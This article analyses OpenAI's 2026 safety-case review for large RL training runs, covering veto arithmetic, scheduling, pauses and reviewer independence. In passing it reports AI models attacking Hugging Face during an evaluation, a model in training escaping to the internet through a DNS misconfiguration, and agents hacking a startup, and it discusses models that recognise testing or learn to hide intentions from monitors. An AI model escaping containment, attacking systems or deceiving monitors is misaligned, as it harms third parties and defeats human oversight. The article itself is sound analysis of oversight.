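OpenAI has adopted a more demanding review, based on safety cases, for its largest RL runs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already extended the idea to decisions about developing a model, including training it.

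OpenAI's guidelines for frontier RL training, published on September 28, 2026, call for documentation that would ideally amount to a full safety case. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Unlike an aircraft maker, which can load a wing until it breaks, a developer can't test a model it hasn't trained yet.

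卜 describes how the review works:

1. The training team writes a case that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissenting report, which looks for gaps in the case and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
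4. Internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check its claims.

Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for developers to track whether a model recognizes when someone is testing it, and to set a level of recognition that would block the run. OpenAI also recommends that the software scoring a model shouldn't see its step-by-step reasoning, since the model might then learn to hide its intentions from monitors. The guidelines don't cover the internal use or release of models. They may also leave out some evaluations, even though OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation.

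The veto makes this review stricter than an IRB's, which decides by majority. Suppose a plan has a serious flaw and each of three reviewers, judging independently, has an even chance of noticing it. A veto by any reviewer who noticed the flaw would stop the plan 87.5% of the time, while a majority vote would stop it 50% of the time. A veto also stops more sound plans. If each reviewer wrongly rejects one sound plan in ten, vetoes would stop about 27% of sound plans, and majority votes about 3%.

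Wrongly vetoing a 60-day run might mean a week of revision, which seems acceptable if a flaw could let a model attack strangers. But three executives who read the same document and want the same release date don't judge independently, so they will miss more flaws than a calculation that assumes independence implies.

卜 reports that OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. In November, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements had slowed its releases. It described the oversight more loosely than in September, saying that its decisions about whether the protections are sufficient "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. That wording seems to let OpenAI decide when to involve the advisory group.

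OpenAI also wants common standards for all frontier developers. Lehane said in September that the company would work with other labs on voluntary standards, beginning with monitoring, without waiting for the government. He also called for shared rules on when development should slow or stop. If rivals had to meet the same standard, a company would lose less by stopping to answer a dissenting report. But it would be less sure that rivals would follow a voluntary standard than a law.

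### Preparing the case before the run starts

How much a review delays a run depends heavily on when the review begins. A project's "critical path" is the chain of steps that determines when the project will finish. A step outside that chain can take longer without delaying the project, up to a point.

A team usually spends weeks on small runs before a frontier run and can write most of its safety case during that time. The table shows a hypothetical schedule.

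| Weeks before the run | Technical work | Safety case |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 6 | The team tries out training methods on small models | It describes the sandbox, network rules and monitors |
| 5 to 4 | It tests the best methods on larger models | A colleague writes the dissenting report |
| 3 to 2 | It chooses training environments | It answers the report, and the leaders review the case |
| 1 | It chooses the starting model | It adds the model's test scores and the final list of environments |

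If the leaders need two days for the last additions and the computers are idle during that time, the review delays the run by two days, and the slowdown factor *S* is 1 + 2/60, or 1.03. If a 22-day review began only once everything was ready, *S* would be 1.37.

Reviewers can also start asking questions before they have anything to approve. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* reports that one project at Partners, the eMERGE site whose fast approval followed years of discussions with its IRB, needed no revisions, while one at Mayo needed 11. The projects differed, so the discussions may not explain the whole difference.

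If the leaders review a plan early, the team may change it afterward. The leaders can reduce this problem by approving limits instead of exact settings, as in the approval for coding tasks.

The leaders also need to hear about behavior that appears only during the run. Suppose they want to examine the model at three points and need two days each time. If training pauses for each review, the run takes six days longer and *S* is 1.10. If the team instead saves a copy of the model for review and continues training, the run loses time only when the leaders object. If each review has a one-in-ten chance of an objection, and each objection means discarding two days of training, the expected loss is 3 × 0.1 × 2, or 0.6 days. But the model keeps acting while the leaders deliberate, so the team should continue training only if it sees no sign of trouble and has good reason to trust the containment.

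### What developers gave up in 2026

AI developers accepted much longer delays than these in 2026, though mostly to repair their systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments, attacked them to find weaknesses and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned frontier RL run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to check the new safeguards. OpenAI's September post *Path to Astra* says the hold ended on August 28.

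The next halt lasted 11 days, after a model in training reached the internet on September 20. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the model exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks.

Engineers needed OpenAI's two-week pause and its 11-day halt to rebuild systems, so the combined 25 days don't measure how much delay a review would cause, though they slightly exceed Boston University's median for full-board review. A committee that read the engineers' plans in an afternoon could not have made them finish sooner. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that people could not proceed with their work until the upgrades were finished, according to Business Today's *OpenAI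 to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

The pauses do show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks and recover. A planned review of the same length should do less damage than an emergency halt, because managers can schedule other work around it. But staff who accept a halt after their models have attacked another company may be less patient with a review before a routine run.

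OpenAI and Anthropic both held back work in 2026, so their pauses also don't show what a company would lose by waiting while its main rival carried on as usual.

### Reviewers inside and outside the company

OpenAI's own leaders hold the vetoes over its training runs, and they are also responsible for getting models finished. They know the systems better than any outsider, but a deadline can affect their judgment. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a report by The New York Times, describes emails in which two employees warned executives, months before the July attack, that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. A spokesperson said the company takes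 such concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

Under the new guidelines, one of those employees could have put the warning in a dissenting report, and the training team would have had to answer it. Leaders who wanted to release the models on time would still have made the final decision. OpenAI has tried to change those leaders' incentives. 卜 reports that the senior leader in charge of a run is directly responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.

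A dissenting report is useful only if its author feels free to be blunt. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report, says they had warned colleagues about new model designs that could be harder to understand or control. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and denied dismissing them for raising concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Even if OpenAI is right, an employee who has to write the next dissenting report may worry about going too far.

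Outside reviewers don't depend on the company for their careers, and both developers have promised to give some of them access. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes OpenAI as saying it is committed to embedding external assessors and was finalizing contracts with them. Anthropic has given METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices, hardware and internal tools, and tells its employees to share information with them, except in categories such as model architecture.

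That exception could matter for reviewing a training run. A model's design affects how well people can monitor its reasoning, which is what worried the three researchers at OpenAI. A reviewer who doesn't know the design may have to rely on the developer's assurance that the monitors will work.

Giving outsiders access is also different from giving them a vote. METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a short visit, but unlike the outside members of an IRB or biosafety committee, they had no vote on whether a run could go ahead.

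A company could give an outside reviewer a limited version of the veto, such as the power to delay a run by up to five days and require the leaders to answer an objection in writing. A five-day delay would add about 8% to a 60-day run. If the reviewer delayed a quarter of such runs by that much, the average delay would be about 2%.

Outside review can be quick. Independent IRBs can review a simple study in about a week for a modest fee. But the client chooses and pays the board, so it can look for a lenient one, and AI developers could do the same with their assessors. In September, OpenAI endorsed two California bills that address this problem, both of which had passed the legislature and were on their way to the governor. Lehane explains that SB 813 would create a process for designating qualified independent assessors, and that AB 1405 would set registration and independence requirements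 for AI auditors. The bills could make it harder for a company to pick a lenient reviewer, but they wouldn't by themselves increase the small number of people who can judge a frontier training run.
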